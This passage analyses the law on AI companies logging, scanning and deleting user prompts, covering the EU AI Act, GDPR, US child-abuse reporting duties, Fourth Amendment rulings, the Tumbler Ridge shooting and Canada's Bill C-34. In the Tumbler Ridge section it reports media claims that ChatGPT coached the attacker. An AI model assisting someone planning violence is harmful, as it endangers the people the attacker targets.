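Among these rules, only the AI Act requires logs of how people use an AI system. The requirement covers systems the Act calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit. A general chatbot is not high-risk by itself. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces, the minimum log must include the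 input data that led to a match but not the faces that matched nothing, so match-and-discard would satisfy that part of the law.

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns of it. Neither law requires developers to store prompts to detect incidents, so a company that keeps fewer records may have fewer incidents to report.

### Why flagged images stay

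The US law on child abuse material works similarly. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report such material to a national clearinghouse as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for knowingly failing to report, and $1 million for a repeat offense. But the law does not require providers to monitor, scan or search users' content, according to a PolicyRisk summary.

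A provider that submits a report must also preserve what it reported. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the preservation period from 90 days to a year. This duty helps explain why OpenAI keeps suspected images for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention (ZDR). A classifier's flag probably does not yet give the provider actual knowledge, so a person has to review the image, which must be kept until then. OpenAI also makes customers with ZDR responsible for any reporting duties of their own.

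### When a court orders a company to stop deleting

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered consumer plans and ordinary API use, so it prevented OpenAI from keeping its promise to delete the data of a vast number of people unconnected to the lawsuit.

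OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The order did not affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve. That protection is strong, but a court could conceivably order an AI company to start logging prompts. In 2007 a federal court in California issued a similar order, requiring the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to preserve visitor data that existed only briefly in its servers' memory. If an AI company ran its models in sealed hardware, logging would require new software with a new fingerprint, and customers who checked the attestation could notice the change.

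### Duties to delete

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. Breaking these principles can lead to a fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

A company that checks prompts for misuse will often rely on its "legitimate interest" in preventing abuse. It then has to show that the interest is lawful, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that users' rights do not outweigh it. If a sealed check catches the same offenders as a 30-day log, the company will struggle to show that it needs the log. Anthropic and OpenAI would answer that some attacks are visible only across many requests, but the lack of published figures on those attacks weakens that argument legally as well as scientifically.

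Encrypting or scrambling personal data does not by itself take it outside the GDPR. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that data with the names replaced might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in it. Under this ruling, the numbers 32 and 9 in the earlier matching example might not be personal data for the list holder that received them, but they would still be personal data for the provider, which knows whose numbers they are.

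Companies want more certainty. *Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 12 November the advertising trade body IAB Europe asked regulators to treat encrypted matching, sealed processors and similar tools as evidence of compliance and at least as a reason to reduce fines. It also wants them to count in the legitimate-interest test. Advertisers would benefit from such a rule, and both of the guide's live examples trace back to Google. EU governments are negotiating changes to the definition of personal data, which could affect private matching more than any guideline.

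Canada's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would require many online services to verify or estimate users' ages, and to destroy the personal information they collect for this once the check is complete. The first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada would also require companies to keep all records needed to determine whether they are complying. A company would therefore have to prove that it had checked people's ages without keeping the personal information it used, which anonymous credentials and signed audit logs can help with.

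### Is checking everyone a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a police dog's sniff of luggage at an airport was not a search, because the bag stays closed and the sniff reveals only whether it contains illegal drugs. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a car stopped for speeding. The court said that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals nothing else does not invade anyone's legitimate privacy.

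This is the best legal argument for match-and-discard. Comparing photos with a list of known child abuse images comes close to the ideal dog, because the images are illegal to possess and the check reveals nothing about other photos. A misuse classifier for prompts is much less like that dog. Asking about the fatal dose of a heart drug is legal, even if it breaks a company's rules. The classifier's flags can also be wrong, as about 99 percent were in the earlier example with 100 prohibited conversations among 10 million. Justice Souter objected in *Caballes* that the infallible dog was a legal fiction, citing tests in which dogs gave false alerts 12.5 to 60 percent of the time.

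The Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies, so an AI company may scan prompts as a condition of service. Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has matched to a known illegal image and sent to them, if no employee has looked at it. Federal appeals courts covering Texas (*Reddick*, 2018) and Ohio (*Miller*, 2020) have let police open such a file without a warrant, because the match already established what it was. The courts covering California (*Wilson*, 2021) and New York (*Maher*, 2024) held that police need a warrant.

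Under these rulings, police in California would probably need a warrant to open a conversation that a sealed classifier flagged but no employee read. A company that keeps its staff from reading users' conversations could therefore also keep police from reading them without a warrant.

If a law forced companies to scan, they could become agents of the government and their scans could become government searches. That is a good reason for Congress to require reporting but not scanning. Bill C-34 likewise imposes no general duty to search users' content, although regulations could require technology that stops people from uploading child abuse material.

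The newest decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant for data on every phone that had been within 150 meters around that time. Google supplied anonymized locations for 19 devices, then more of the movements of nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June the court held, six to three, that getting this data was a search, even though it covered only two hours and a company held it. The court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would already have ruled against the warrant's later steps, because the officers themselves chose whose data to see next.

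The majority compared location records with emails, documents and photos, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. Prompts fit that description well, so police would probably need a warrant for an AI company's logs too. Chatrie himself may gain little from the ruling. The digital rights group EFF notes that the lower courts allowed the evidence because police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

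One passage in *Chatrie* counts against match-and-discard. The government argued that following someone home would probably be a search, but that Chatrie had not gone home. The court replied that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". An agency therefore can't justify checking a million people by pointing out that it found only one match.

The dog-sniff argument may still hold, because it depends on what a method could ever reveal, not only on what it revealed in one case. The encrypted search proposed for the Arizona bank robbers could reveal only the phone numbers present at all three robberies. But being near three banks is not a crime, and the matching phone could have belonged to a delivery driver. The argument is therefore convincing when a search looks for items on a list of contraband, but weak when the list describes suspicious behavior.

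European courts have dealt with the question more directly. Police in Bavaria used cameras that read every passing license plate, compared it with a wanted list and immediately deleted the plates that did not match. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that with such deletion, a check did not interfere with the other drivers' rights. In 2018 it reversed itself and held that the check interferes with the rights of everyone it covers, whatever the result. Such a check can still be lawful, but the state has to justify it for all the drivers, not only those it stops.

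EU lawmakers have been similarly cautious about message scanning. Companies need an exemption from the EU's confidentiality rules to scan private messages for child abuse material. The EU created a temporary exemption in 2021 and extended it to 3 April 2026. The permanent law that the Commission proposed in 2022 could have forced companies to scan messages, including on encrypted services. In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that scanning should be limited to people under suspicion, excluding encrypted messages, and in November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their own position. The confidentiality rules cover messages between people, so they probably don't apply to chatbot conversations, which would fall mainly under the GDPR.

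### The account OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that before the ban, automated review had flagged descriptions of gun violence and about a dozen employees had then examined the posts.

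O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to report the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold at the time. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a date in a chat. Under the new criteria, it would report the same account today. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

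The misuse check worked in this case, although the case is sometimes treated as an argument for more logging. A provider that kept only flagged conversations would have had the same posts to review in June 2025. If there was a mistake, it was in the human decision that followed. The second account is better evidence for keeping records, because OpenAI could not have gone back and found it if it had kept nothing about unflagged users. An anonymous credential limited to one per person might have prevented the second account, but OpenAI would then have had no name to give the police.

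Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer plans. If it had covered the account, OpenAI's staff would have seen only a signal such as "violence, severe", and would have had no text to help them judge whether an attack was likely.

Investigators also want the chats as evidence about OpenAI. Media reports in September suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for the attacker's interactions with its products, and in September ordered the company to produce them. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026). The province is considering legal action, and several victims and families have sued.

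If OpenAI had deleted the conversations 30 days after the ban, they would have been gone by the end of July 2025, more than six months before the shooting, and nobody could have established what the chatbot said. Besides protecting users from the company, deletion protects the company from its users and their victims. Keeping flagged text for two years, as Anthropic may, would have preserved the conversations until after the shooting, but only those that a classifier had flagged.

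### Who decides when to call the police

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", according to The Logic. Bill C-34 would have a regulator issue guidelines on when an online service should notify the federal police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a lower bar than the one OpenAI applied in 2025, since it does not require an imminent plan. The guidelines would not create a firm duty to report.

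Chatbot operators would also have to disclose their criteria for contacting the police and how often they did so. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people, which it could do without keeping a record.

Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) describes a House of Commons committee still holding hearings on the bill in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expects changes. An Epoch Times opinion piece warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue will make companies too cautious. That is likely, because a company risks far more by missing a killer than by reporting an innocent novelist. Companies that report more people also keep more text about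 them.

### How to contest a flag when the text is gone

A user wrongly banned by an AI company needs to show what they wrote. Under the GDPR, a person can demand human review of a decision made by software alone if it seriously affects them, and the reviewer needs a record to read. Bill C-34 would let social media users argue their case and ask for reconsideration when a company removes a post as child abuse material or as an intimate image shared without consent. The bill's duties for chatbot operators include no equivalent for a user who loses an account.

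The company does not have to hold the text itself. It could keep only a fingerprint:

1. When the classifier flags a conversation, the user's device and the company's server both compute a hash of the text mixed with a long random number.
2. The company stores the hash and deletes the text. The device keeps the text and the random number.
3. If the user appeals, they submit both, and the company computes the hash again. If it matches, this is the conversation that the classifier flagged.

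The user cannot substitute a more innocent conversation, and the company cannot claim that the user wrote something else. Facebook has used a related method, message franking, to let people report abusive encrypted messages without Facebook reading everyone's conversations. Investigators who seized a suspect's phone could also use the hash to confirm that a chat on it was genuine.

The method fails when the user has lost the phone, or when an offender has wiped it. It also requires the user to know about the flag. When social media companies notify users about flagged posts, Bill C-34 would forbid them from revealing that they have reported a post to the police. This avoids alerting offenders, but an innocent person who doesn't know about the report cannot appeal, and might delete the only copy of the conversation that would clear them.
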